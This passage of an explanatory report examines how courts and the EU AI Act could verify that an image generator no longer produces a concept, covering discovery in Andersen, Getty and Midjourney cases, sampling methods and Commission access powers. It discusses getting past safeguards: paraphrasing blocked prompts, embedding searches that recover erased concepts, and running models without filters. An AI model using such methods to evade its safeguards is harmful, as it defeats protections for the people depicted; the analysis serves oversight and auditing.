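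This precedent could make it harder to verify a removal. The people best qualified to test whether a concept has gone are those who have published ways to bring it back, such as Pham and colleagues or Weng and colleagues, and a company could describe their work as an attack on its safeguards. The comparison with Nightshade is imperfect, because Nightshade is meant to make training go wrong, while searching for an erased concept does not damage the model. Specialists in concept erasure are also scarcer than experts in image generation, which would strengthen the case for giving a particular one access. An expert could reduce the risk of exclusion by agreeing to pause related research until the suit ended, but that is a lot to ask of an academic when a case can last for years.

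### Finding someone willing to testify

Six months later, the artists told the court they wanted more time, partly because they were having difficulty finding "a qualified machine learning expert willing to serve as a testifying expert". They also cited their amended complaint and the complexity of the technology.

The companies thought no extension was necessary. They said the artists had never mentioned changing the schedule before, and that any slow progress was due to the artists' own delays. Runway complained that the artists' lawyers had twice attended meetings about their own document requests and refused to discuss the substance.

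The artists wanted a deadline extended, so it is hard to know how much of the difficulty was real. But their statement is consistent with the judge's earlier finding that other experts existed. She had considered whether other people were qualified, and the companies had pointed to the hundreds of researchers who had published papers on text-to-image models. Few of those researchers may want to spend months preparing reports and being questioned by the companies' lawyers, especially if they hope to work for an AI company or receive funding from one. Companies that control access to evidence also tend to employ many experts themselves.

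The shortage of specialists limits what discovery can achieve in practice. Lawyers can read 79,257 pages of documents, but they need a specialist to tell them whether a few hundred lines of code implement a filter or edit the weights.

### The case at the end of 2026

On 12 January 2026 the artists asked Judge Orrick for permission to file a third amended complaint, with new evidence of copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt. They wrote that the defendants' own documents "reveal additional infringement", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Artist Plaintiffs seek leave to file 3rd amended complaint* (2026). The published accounts do not make clear whether he allowed it. The allegation is unproven, but it is the best indication so far that discovery has turned up something the artists could not have learned by using the products.

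The judge has postponed the summary judgment hearing twice this year. At that hearing, each side can ask him to decide claims without a trial, and he will also decide whether the case can proceed as a class action. In February he moved it from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027. On 28 September he moved it to 29 September 2027, although Stability opposed the change.

The September order also moved the deadline for opening expert reports from 9 October to 8 December 2026. Replies to those reports continue until March 2027, and expert discovery closes on 12 April. The parties had expected a jury trial on 5 April 2027, but PayAuthors reports that there is now no trial date. Judge Orrick wrote that he does not expect to grant any more extensions.

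The September 2027 hearing will come more than four and a half years after the artists sued. Companies can release new image models weeks apart, so by the time a court establishes exactly what a company removed from a model, the company might no longer offer that model.

### What discovery could prove about a removal

Discovery could show whether the company changed its model or only put a filter in front of it, which the Grok testers could not determine. Source code and its revision history would show what filters existed and when the company added them. They might also include the script that performed an erasure edit, although the script would not prove that anyone ran it on the version customers use.

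Internal test results would be the most valuable documents for checking a model-level claim. A company can test its model with the filters off, which an outsider cannot do without a raw endpoint. If a company's own report showed that the unfiltered model produced a protected character in 12 per cent of images, that would refute the claim for the version tested, and the company could not easily blame the tester's methods. A clean internal report would be weaker evidence, because the company chose the prompts. An outside expert would want to see the prompts, the images and any tests the company decided not to write up.

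Engineers' messages can show what a company knew. If an engineer wrote "the block works but the model still does it perfectly," that would undermine a public statement that the character had been removed. Cen and Alur note that black-box testing cannot reveal what developers intended, and messages are among the few sources that can. But messages are easy to misread, because the engineer may have been guessing, exaggerating or discussing a version that was never released.

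The search limits can exclude important messages. If the lawyers search for "erasure" but the engineers called the project "ablation" or used a code name, the search will find nothing. The order in Andersen provides some protection by requiring a company to give the other side its search terms and, on request, to estimate what share of the relevant documents its review found.

Sworn testimony can fill some of the remaining gaps. The court's *Stipulated Order Entering Deposition Protocol* (2025) allows the artists to question each company for up to 13 hours through representatives who testify on its behalf, in addition to the 30 individual witnesses. In a dispute over removal, a lawyer could ask which file of weights the public product loads, whether that file differs from the one before the edit, and who checked. The answers would bear on whether users get the model that an auditor examined,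 which is hard to establish with enclaves and statistical tests. A representative who lied would risk prosecution, which gives the answers some weight, but they are still the company's word and the representative may be mistaken.

None of this evidence could confirm a weight-level claim, because documents and witnesses can only describe the company's own attempts to bring a concept back. To confirm one, the artists' expert would need access to the weights through discovery and permission to run tests on them.

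### Why the public may never see the evidence

The protective order binds the artists' own lawyers and experts, so if one of them found proof that a company's statement about its model was false, they could not simply publish it. The companies also keep secrets from each other. When a lawyer asks a witness about attorneys'-eyes-only material, in-house lawyers for the other companies must leave the deposition. In January 2026 the parties were asking the court for another confidentiality label, "Outside Counsel's Eyes Only", for the same reason.

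Some of the court's decisions are partly redacted. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Andersen v. Stability AI* reports that Judge Cisneros ordered Midjourney to answer further questions in a discovery dispute, but every question is blacked out in the public version, so readers can't tell what Midjourney had to explain.

More evidence could become public in 2027. US courts generally require stronger reasons to keep evidence secret when it accompanies a motion for summary judgment, and stronger still when a jury hears it. But a judge can allow the parties to black out trade secrets, and details of how a model works are likely to qualify. The companies could also settle before the hearing. Protective orders usually require each side to return or destroy the other's confidential material when a case ends, so after a settlement the artists might know whether a model still contained their work but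 be unable to tell anyone.

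## Getty Images v. Stability AI and Disney v. Midjourney: blocked prompts and user records

A company sued over its generator's images can offer to block the prompts that produced them. If the other side accepts, nobody has to examine the model. Part of Getty Images v. Stability AI ended in much this way in the English High Court in 2025. The film studios' suit against Midjourney should produce better evidence, because the court has approved a random sample of Midjourney subscribers' prompts and outputs.

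### The claims that Getty dropped

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in January 2023, alleging that the company had scraped millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records that Getty abandoned much of its case shortly before closing submissions. Getty dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It also dropped the claim that the model's output infringed Getty's copyright. Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced the infringing pictures, and Getty accepted that this "substantially achieved" what it could have won.

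A block on listed prompts is a filter that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Outsiders can check it in minutes by typing the prompts into the product, but they learn very little about any other prompt. Stability's own expert, Thomas Brox, testified that rewording a caption should make no real difference to whether a fake Getty watermark appeared on a generated picture, because the concepts the text describes matter, not the wording. If the same holds for copied photographs, a user could get around the block by paraphrasing, unless Stability also blocked paraphrases.

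The block also had limited reach because anyone could download the weights of most versions in the case and run them without Stability's filters. An article in evidence estimated that users had made 690 million images through Stability's official channels, out of a possible total of 12.59 billion.

Getty may have had other reasons for dropping the claims. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, an explainer by lawyers, says that nobody outside the case knows exactly what the parties agreed, and questions whether blocking a limited number of prompts was much of a victory. It says the generated pictures were probably not similar enough to Getty's photographs to prove copying. Getty wrote in June 2025 that its decision to abandon the claims reflected "the impact of oral evidence".

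The court never ruled that blocking was an adequate remedy. In her ruling on the final order in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (Smith, 2025), the judge dismissed the abandoned claims but required the order to record how they had ended, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided them. Stability gave a voluntary undertaking, but the ruling does not set out its terms. The judge saw no need for a formal warning that a breach could be punished, partly because Stability had by then retired all the relevant models. Retiring a model stops the company's own service from using it, but does not show whether the block worked while the model was in use.

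The dispute over outputs therefore ended without anyone editing the model or testing whether it could still make the pictures. A claimant who wants more has to ask the court to order a specific result, as Offlimits did in its case against xAI. The Amsterdam court prohibited a category of image and set a daily penalty for noncompliance.

### Watermarks and two sets of prompts

Getty kept its trade mark claim, which concerned the fake watermarks that Stable Diffusion had learned to draw from watermarked training pictures. For each version of the model, Getty had to prove that at least one user in the UK had received a picture with its mark. Both sides ran experiments, but with very different prompts.

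Getty's solicitors and its expert, Hany Farid, tried to make the model produce watermarks. They copied captions from Getty's website, had ChatGPT reword some of them, and wrote other prompts themselves, a few of which contained one of two stock phrases they expected to produce watermarks. Stability made four images from each of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that users had given early versions of the model.

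| Version | Watermarked images Getty relied on from its watermark experiments | Watermarked images from 1,000 real users' prompts | Did the judge find that a UK user had received a Getty or iStock watermark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 22 | 0 of 4,000 | Yes, both |
| 2.1 | 22 | 0 of 4,000 | Yes, Getty only |
| XL 1.0 | 0 | 0 of 4,000 | No |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0 of 4,000 | No |

The two results for version 1.4 can both be right. Getty's 22 images prove that the model could draw the watermark, but not how often it did so, and Getty accepted that it had no case on likelihood. Stability's 4,000 clean images put an upper limit on the rate for prompts like those in DiffusionDB. Because the images came from 1,000 prompts, with four images each, the cautious limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. According to the article in evidence, Stability's own channels produced two million images a day, so up to 6,000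 a day could still have had a watermark.

The experts broadly agreed on which way each side's prompts erred. Farid and Brox wrote jointly that Getty's prompts probably overestimated how common watermarks were. Brox accepted that Stability's prompts probably underestimated it, because DiffusionDB may lean towards artists, who are less likely to ask for images that resemble news photographs.

Smith then asked whether real users write the kind of prompts that Getty had used. Stability had taken 10,000 prompts from its users' records on three dates that Getty chose. Only one matched five or more words of a Getty caption, and the match was a commonplace phrase about a flower in a desert. Among users of Getty's own image generator, the figure was about 15 in 10,000. Smith found no evidence that Stable Diffusion users pasted in captions, so she disregarded most of Getty's experiments. She accepted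 the prompts with the stock phrases because there was evidence that real users had typed those phrases. She also relied on users' complaints and Stability's internal messages.

The judge came closest to assessing a removal when she considered the two later models, XL and version 1.6. Stability's engineers had discussed watermarks as an obstacle to launching XL, and their messages show that they removed watermarked pictures from the training data. Getty then tried 2,600 times to generate a watermark with the two models and failed. Its separate experiments on copied photographs produced one watermark with XL and three with version 1.6, but the judge considered the prompts unrealistic. She found that inadvertent watermarks stopped being a problem in real use of XL after its release and were never a problem with version 1.6.

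This finding is a reasonable answer to a question about real use, but it is much too weak to support a claim about what the model can do. If Stability had said that XL could not draw a Getty watermark from a text prompt, one generated picture with the watermark would have refuted it, however strange the prompt. A company could therefore win a case like this one and still be wrong to advertise that it had removed the watermark from its model.

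### Whether the weights are a copy

Getty also argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs that Stability had imported into the UK. It relied on a provision of UK law that covers an article if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Unlike the artists in Andersen, Getty did not claim that the weights contain copies.

The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an "article", but held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy. Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images* quotes her finding that Stable Diffusion does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)". Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, describes this as a conclusion on the evidence. But as Mondaq stresses, Getty never argued that the model stores copies, so the court did not have to resolve a dispute about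 it. In their summary of the technology, the two experts agreed that a network can use some of its weights to memorise individual training images. The finding is therefore poor evidence that any particular photograph is absent from the weights, and a claimant who did allege storage could still ask for the weights to be tested.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" and refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to take its case to the Court of Appeal. Mondaq had suggested a decision might come in spring or summer 2027. The appeal is about how to read a statute, so it is very unlikely to involve new tests of the model. Even if Getty wins, Mondaq doubts the ruling would cover a version of the model that users reach only through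 servers abroad, which is how many closed generators work.

### The studios' own prompts

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in federal court in California in June 2025, and the court later joined their case with one from Warner Bros. The studios say that Midjourney infringed copyright by training on their characters and delivering pictures of them to subscribers. They also allege that Midjourney already blocks some content and could block their characters too. Midjourney's defences include fair use and "unclean hands", the argument that the studios' own conduct should count against them.

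To prepare the complaint, the studios' lawyers had people prompt Midjourney for pictures of the characters. Midjourney asked for every prompt they had tried and every picture they had received. The studios agreed to hand over only the prompts that produced the pictures in the complaint and the other pictures Midjourney had returned alongside those pictures.

On 15 June 2026, Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin ruled that the studios could withhold the unused prompts as protected work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, because they would reveal the lawyers' thinking. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* reports that he also reasoned that withholding them would not distort any damages, since the lawyers' prompts were a tiny number beside the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works. The parties were already working out how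 to sample those subscriber prompts. Richlin ordered the studios to produce some information about their own use of AI, according to Atkins (2026) in *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026) reports that Midjourney asked the district judge to overturn parts of the order and that the district judge heard arguments in August. The reported argument concerned the studios' AI development, not the unused prompts.

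Nobody can calculate a success rate from the complaint without knowing how many prompts failed. Suppose it shows 20 pictures of a character, each from a different prompt. If those were the only successes, the rate would be 80 per cent for 25 prompts tried and 0.1 per cent for 20,000. At the lower rate, an ordinary user would rarely get the character by accident. The lawyers may also have left out successes that looked less striking, so a prompt missing from the complaint did not necessarily fail.

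If the studios disclose only prompts that produced the character at least once, the results will overstate how often the generator produces it, even when all the images from those prompts are counted. Suppose each prompt returns four images and each image has an independent 10 per cent chance of showing the character. About 34 per cent of prompts will then produce at least one image of the character. Among the images from those prompts, the average share showing the character is 0.10/0.34, or about 29 per cent, nearly three times the true rate.

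A law professor's commentary, *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, criticises the ruling for making it harder to question how well a company's safeguards work. It suggests that if a company shows it tried to prevent infringing pictures, the claimant should have to do more to prove that the safeguards failed. *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence*, by the lawyer Kelly Twigger, reports that another magistrate judge, in a music publishers' case against Anthropic, considered the number of prompts needed to produce each example relevant.

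The order does not stop Midjourney from searching its own records for the studios' attempts, if it can identify their accounts. The owner of a closed generator usually has this advantage over anyone who tests the public product. An independent auditor has no litigation strategy to protect, so it should publish the number of attempts it made, and preferably set that number before testing.

### Drawing 385 records for each character

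On 10 August 2026, Richlin approved a plan for sampling the prompts and pictures of subscribers who had used Midjourney's private "stealth mode". The two sides had negotiated the plan. Twigger describes the order in detail and confirms that it belongs to the studios' case. A companion order applies the same method to public prompts.

Midjourney stores each request and its results as a "job". The parties agreed a list of keywords for each character or group of characters, and Midjourney searches its database for jobs that match. If a list matches fewer than 385 jobs, it hands over all of them. Otherwise it draws a random sample of 385, a number that comes from the standard formula for estimating a percentage to within five points, 95 per cent of the time:

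$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384.2$$

The 0.5s assume that half the jobs show the character, which is the case that needs the largest sample. Once the total number of jobs is large, it hardly affects the sample size. If 50 million jobs matched the keywords and 70 per cent of the sample shows the character, the estimate is 35 million jobs, give or take 2.5 million.

To draw the jobs, Midjourney calculates a hash of each job's identification number with SHA-256, a public function. The hashes look random, so Midjourney sorts them and takes the 385 jobs with the lowest hashes. Anyone with the identification numbers can repeat the calculation, so Midjourney cannot secretly choose convenient jobs from the list. It must also give the studios every matching identification number with its hash, and a signed certificate that it followed the method.

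These checks make it hard to cheat on the draw, but Midjourney could more easily cheat by leaving an embarrassing job off the list, because the hashes would not reveal the gap. The studios could catch this only if they knew of a job that should be there. They could look for their own investigators' jobs, if those fall within the search, but pointing to a missing one might reveal a prompt that the studios have just fought to keep secret. An auditor who didn't need to keep the prompts secret could create a few dozen jobs from ordinary accounts and check later that they all appear on the list.

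For each sampled job, the studios receive the prompt, the pictures or videos, the date and more than 20 other fields. One field identifies any earlier job the user was building on, which helps show how many steps a picture took. Others record whether Midjourney moderated or flagged the job and which keywords the job matched. For public prompts, Midjourney must first supply a report, without pictures, of every matching job. It must then produce the sampled pictures, even if their public links no longer work.

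Both sides may use the sample to estimate how many jobs show a character, and neither may argue that it is unrepresentative. Midjourney can still dispute whether any picture infringes copyright.

Subscribers' unsuccessful prompts are included, unlike the lawyers' unused ones. In the copyright cases against OpenAI, a magistrate judge had already held that ChatGPT records without copied text were relevant to fair use, and she ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million records. That sample is much larger than Midjourney's, but according to Twigger, the claimants had no comparable way to check how OpenAI had selected it.

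### What records and test prompts can each reveal

User records are the best evidence of how often a product delivered a character to its users. An auditor's prompts cannot measure this, because the auditor chooses them rather than users. Records can also show what the product did before the company added a filter or replaced the model, while an auditor can test only the current version.

The Midjourney sample works well for measuring common events but poorly for rare ones. If none of the 385 jobs showed the character, the true rate could still be about 0.8 per cent, which is 80,000 jobs in a group of ten million. The sample also gives only a rough measure of whether a new block worked. If half the sampled jobs came from before the block and half from after, the margin of error on the change would be about ten percentage points. The studios could detect a fall from 70 to 40 per cent, but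 not reliably one from 70 to 65.

The keywords create a bigger problem. A search for the Minions will also find prompts about an evil king's minions, which lowers the measured rate. More seriously, it will miss prompts that describe a character without naming it, and in tests of erasure methods such descriptions often worked when names failed. If Midjourney blocked the characters' names, determined users would switch to descriptions, which the search would miss. The sample could then show a large improvement even if subscribers were receiving as many pictures of the characters as before. To judge a block, an auditor would need a second random sample, from all jobs, and would have to look for the character in the pictures. That sample would have to be much larger, because any one character will appear in only a small share of all jobs.

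An auditor's own prompts are better than user records at finding outputs that the product can generate but users have not yet requested, or have requested too rarely to appear in a sample. Getty's experiments produced watermarks from version 1.4, while 1,000 random prompts produced none. An auditor can also use their own prompts on the day a new version is released, before it has any user records.

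Neither method can distinguish the effects of the model from those of its filters while the tester sees only finished jobs. The moderation fields might help, since a job that Midjourney flagged after generation would show that the model had made something that triggered the filter. But a prompt that Midjourney blocked before generation has no image, and may not be stored as a job at all.

A court could avoid this problem by ordering the company to take a random sample of real prompts, including blocked ones, remove the users' names, and run the prompts through a raw endpoint that bypasses the filter. The results would show how often the model draws the character when given prompts that the filter blocks.

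## The EU AI Act: the Commission's power to demand access to a model

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission can evaluate certain models without waiting for a lawsuit. The detailed rules it adopted in July 2026 list weights among the things it may ask for. A court, by contrast, can order a company to open up its image model only in a case that somebody has brought, and a protective order may keep the findings secret. The artists in Andersen have apparently not got as far as the weights in nearly four years of litigation.

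Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act applies to companies that offer AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on them. The network that generates the images in ChatGPT is a model or part of one, while the image feature as users see it, including its filters, is a system. This distinction makes it harder to check a removal, because the Commission's widest powers of access are over models, but the Act's only direct limit on what an image generator may produce applies to systems.

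### When the Commission may evaluate a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on models, evaluate a model. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, sets out two grounds. The AI Office may check whether a company is meeting its obligations, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the EU as a whole, in the small group of models that the Act classes as posing them. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board but does not need its approval. The Board has one representative from each member state, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

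For most image models only the compliance ground is available, and it is narrow. Article 53 requires the company behind a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. None of these duties limits what the model can draw. Falsely advertising that a model can no longer draw nudes would not breach any of them, although it might break consumer law.

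The documentation could still give the AI Office grounds to demand access, because it must describe how the company selected and cleaned its training data, including any filtering. Suppose a company writes that it filtered out all explicit images. The AI Office would first ask for evidence, such as the filtering code or an estimate of how many images the filter missed. If the company sent only a one-page summary, the AI Office could argue that this was insufficient and demand access to the model. If the model produced nude pictures when run without its safety filters, that would be a reason to doubt the documentation. It would not prove that the company had lied, since Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced some nude pictures after its developers had filtered the training data.

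A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. The fines can reach 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards.

### What the Commission can ask to see

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Each decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, and the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. Article 2 lists six kinds of access without defining them. The table gives the most natural reading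 of each for an image generator.

| Access listed in Article 2 | What it could mean for an image generator | What it could test |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interfaces (APIs) | The product's own interface, or a raw endpoint | The system-level claim through the product; the model-level claim through a raw endpoint |
| Internal access | The company's own testing tools and unreleased versions | The model-level claim, including a comparison with the model before an edit |
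| Source code | Code for the filters, prompt rewriting and any erasure edit | Which method of removal the company used, but not whether it worked |
| Model weights | A copy of the weights, or supervised use of them | The weight-level claim, through embedding searches and further training |
| Hosting infrastructure | The servers that run the public product | Whether users get the version that the Commission examined |
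| Inspecting and modifying the system state | Reading and changing embeddings, latents and activations while the model draws | The weight-level claim, through tests such as SAE-Audit |

With all six, the Commission could run any of the published tests for erased concepts. It could disprove a claim that a concept has been removed from the model's weights, but it still could not confirm one.

With access to the hosting infrastructure, an official could hash the file that the live product loads and compare the result with the hash of the file under evaluation. The company could still swap the files afterwards or show the official only some of its servers, but deceiving a regulator that can fine it is riskier than misleading an outside auditor.

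Article 2 adds that the access may include, among other things, every level of access the company gives its own employees. This makes it much harder for a company to say that it has no raw endpoint, because its engineers have probably run the model with the filters off. They could not otherwise have measured how much the filters catch. The company must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. In a test of the model-level claim, a prompt rewriter left switched on would be such a constraint, and a guidance setting the tester could not change would arguably be one too.

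The Commission can set minimum speed requirements, which matter because a company could delay a test for months without refusing any request. At one image a minute, generating the 3,000 clean images needed to put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent would take about two days. The embedding searches in M-ErasureBench took 1,500 steps for each of 150 pictures, so at one step a minute, testing a single concept would take about five months.

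The Commission may also require the company to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This would stop the company from recording the test prompts, but the company would also lose its usual means of noticing that someone was copying the weights. The Commission would also need to use its access to the servers to check that the logging had stopped.

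The company may eventually learn the prompts even if its logs are disabled. Before it can fine the company, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply and can obtain the documents that the findings mention, apart from confidential passages. If the findings rely on particular prompts, the company will presumably see them, so the Commission would be wise to leave some of its prompts out of the findings.

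### Training data and earlier versions

The list in Article 2 does not include training data. The list is not exhaustive, and the company must give access to "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs, but it could argue that a dataset is not an element of the model. The AI Office can request information about the data separately. Without the dataset itself, the Office would be in much the same position as the artists in Andersen, who could not check the datasets that Midjourney withheld.

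A similar dispute could arise over the weights from before an edit, which several tests need for comparison. A company might argue that it never released the original model and that the Commission is entitled only to the one on the market. The Commission has good grounds to reply that an erasure edit would not create a separate model, because its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything a company does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. However, the Commission cannot obtain the original weights if the company has deleted them.

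### Choosing the experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation for it. When it judges an expert's independence, Regulation 2026/1755 tells it to consider three things:

- whether the expert shares owners, management, staff or resources with an AI company
- whether the Commission has appointed the expert to conduct evaluations before
- whether the expert has had a contract with the company under evaluation, or with any other AI company, in at least the previous 12 months.

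The Commission weighs these factors, so a small contract eleven months ago would not automatically exclude someone. It can choose experts from a standing list, appoint members of the Act's scientific panel directly, or use the EU's procurement rules.

The American court in Andersen barred Ben Zhao from the most confidential evidence because he builds tools that attack image generators. The EU's criteria for experts instead concern ties to AI companies, and they do not exclude people for research that companies dislike. The Act also requires experts to be objective, so a company might object that a well-known critic is not. But the Commission may end an appointment because of such an objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. Someone like Zhao would therefore have a much better chance of seeing the weights under the Act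 than in the American court.

The contract rule may be the bigger obstacle in practice. Some specialists in concept erasure work for AI companies, as Kim and Qi do at Amazon, and others may have consulted for one recently. Experts must also keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security throughout their appointment. A university group without secure computers would need to borrow some.

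### Which image models are general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. An image generator may meet this definition, even though drawing pictures may sound like a single task. The Act's recitals, the introductory notes that explain a law's purpose, give large generative models as a typical example and include images among their outputs.

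The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a simpler test. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The test is only indicative, so a company can argue that a model above the threshold is too specialised to count, and the Commission can argue that a smaller one is general enough.

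Stable Diffusion 2.0 would probably have fallen just short. If its 150,000 hours of processor time were on Nvidia A100 chips, which can perform at most about $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, the total could not have exceeded

$$150{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{23}$$

Training rarely uses more than half of a chip's maximum speed, so the real figure was probably below $10^{23}$. A thousand of the newer H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, would reach the threshold in about three days. The image models that large companies sell today are therefore very likely general-purpose models, although few companies publish the figures needed to check.

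The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, which the same thousand chips would need about ten months to perform. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable. A stand-alone image generator is probably below the threshold, but if a company builds image generation into its main language model, the combined model may well exceed it.

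That design choice could matter a great deal for a removal claim. Companies with models in the higher class have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office can evaluate those models without first showing that the company's paperwork was insufficient. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale, so millions of sexual images of real people might qualify. The company would probably reply that this risk comes from its product and that the product's filters have already reduced it.

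### The ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

The Act directly limits output through two prohibitions in Article 5. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, added both, and they have applied since 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material.

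A company may not offer a system in the EU that is intended to produce such material, for example a "nudification" app. It also may not offer a general image generator if people can foreseeably and reproducibly obtain the material from it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse. A person or business that uses a system breaks the ban only by using it in order to make such material, so generating an image by accident is not an offence under the Act.

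The ban covers less than readers might expect from the public argument about Grok in January. Recital 12 excludes realistic, partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity, so the ban will usually not cover a picture of a real woman in a bikini, even if it was made without her consent. Such pictures may still break national laws, and the Amsterdam court's order against xAI did not depend on this ban.

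The word "reproducible" also presumably means that a tester would have to obtain the result more than once, with the same prompt or similar ones. Success rates as high as those in Reuters' test of Grok would surely be enough if the pictures showed what the Act prohibits. A prompt that works once in 2,000 attempts is a much harder case, even though a million such attempts a day would produce 500 images. The Act sets no minimum success rate or sample size.

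Testing also raises legal problems. Under Recital 13, the ban on child abuse material should not prevent testers from using a system for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it fail) and evaluation, where national law recognises a "without right" defence. Because this protection depends on the country, a tester would have to check that it exists before generating anything. The ban on intimate images of adults has no such exception, but it applies only to images made without consent, so a research group could test with photographs of willing colleagues, as Reuters did.

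### Whether filters are enough

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards a company could use, including data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design, output controls, guardrails on prompts, content classification and filtering, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and a procedure for acting on reports. Only data cleaning and refusal training change what a model learns, and refusal training may affect only the chat model. The recital does not mention concept erasure. Erasure would still count as a safeguard because the list is not exhaustive, but no company has to use it.

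Filters can therefore be enough if they work. The recital also says that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to generate images, so a company could comply even if its model readily generated prohibited images with the filters off. The company has to be able to defend a claim about the whole system, including its filters.

It does have to defend that claim with evidence. According to the recital, the safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. A company that has never measured its failure rate would struggle to show this. Outsiders can investigate the state of the art without special access by sending the same prompts to several products, as Reuters did. Evidence like the refusals Reuters got from Grok's competitors would make it hard for xAI to call its safeguards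 state-of-the-art.

The safeguards also have to withstand misuse that a company could reasonably foresee, including attempts to get around them without significant technical modification. Rewording a prompt is clearly foreseeable and requires no technical skill, so a block on a fixed list of prompts, like the one Getty accepted from Stability AI, would probably not be adequate. Searching for an embedding or retraining the model probably does count as significant technical modification, so the ban gives a company little reason to make its weights resistant to those tests.

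Knowing what the model does without its filters would still help the AI Office judge how fragile the safeguards are. Suppose two products each return a prohibited image for 0.5 per cent of hostile prompts. With the filters off, one model does so for 50 per cent and the other for 1 per cent. A user who bypasses the filters will raise the rate a hundredfold in the first product but only double it in the second. Both companies may comply with the ban today, but the first company's compliance depends almost entirely on nobody bypassing its filters.

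The Commission published draft guidelines on the two prohibitions the day the prohibitions took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The new guidelines will supplement its older ones on prohibited practices, which the Commission describes as non-binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft could change before adoption, so for now the recitals are a firmer basis for deciding whether a filter is adequate.

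### Who can inspect a product

For most well-known closed generators, the AI Office is the sole authority enforcing the EU's ban on AI nudification apps. The omnibus regulation gives it exclusive responsibility, with a few exceptions, for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for systems that are part of a very large online platform. ChatGPT's image feature should come under the first rule, and Grok in X could come under either. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* describes national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products sold in each country are safe and legal, as the ban's primary enforcers. This is right for a small app built on another company's model.

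The powers that come with this responsibility differ from those in Article 92.

| | Evaluating a model | Investigating a system |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The AI Office only | The AI Office or a national authority, depending on who made the system and the model |
| Condition for acting | Insufficient information, or systemic risk | Reasonable grounds for suspicion before a formal investigation, though the AI Office can use its powers earlier |
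| Access to the technology | Interfaces, source code, weights, servers, internal state | The AI Office can order the company to provide access to the system and explain it |
| Inspection of premises | Not mentioned in Article 92 | The AI Office can enter premises in the EU, copy records and question staff |
| Outside experts | Yes | Yes |
| Main rules it can check | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary, plus risk duties for the largest models | The bans on intimate images and child abuse material |

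The right to question staff on the spot could be very useful, because officials could ask engineers the questions a lawyer would ask in a deposition, without waiting months for one. But the inspection power stops at the EU's borders, so officials cannot inspect a data centre in Virginia. An American company might have only a sales office in the EU, with nobody there who knows how the model works. Officials may also need permission from a national judge, who can consider whether the measures are excessive or arbitrary, but not whether the inspection is necessary.

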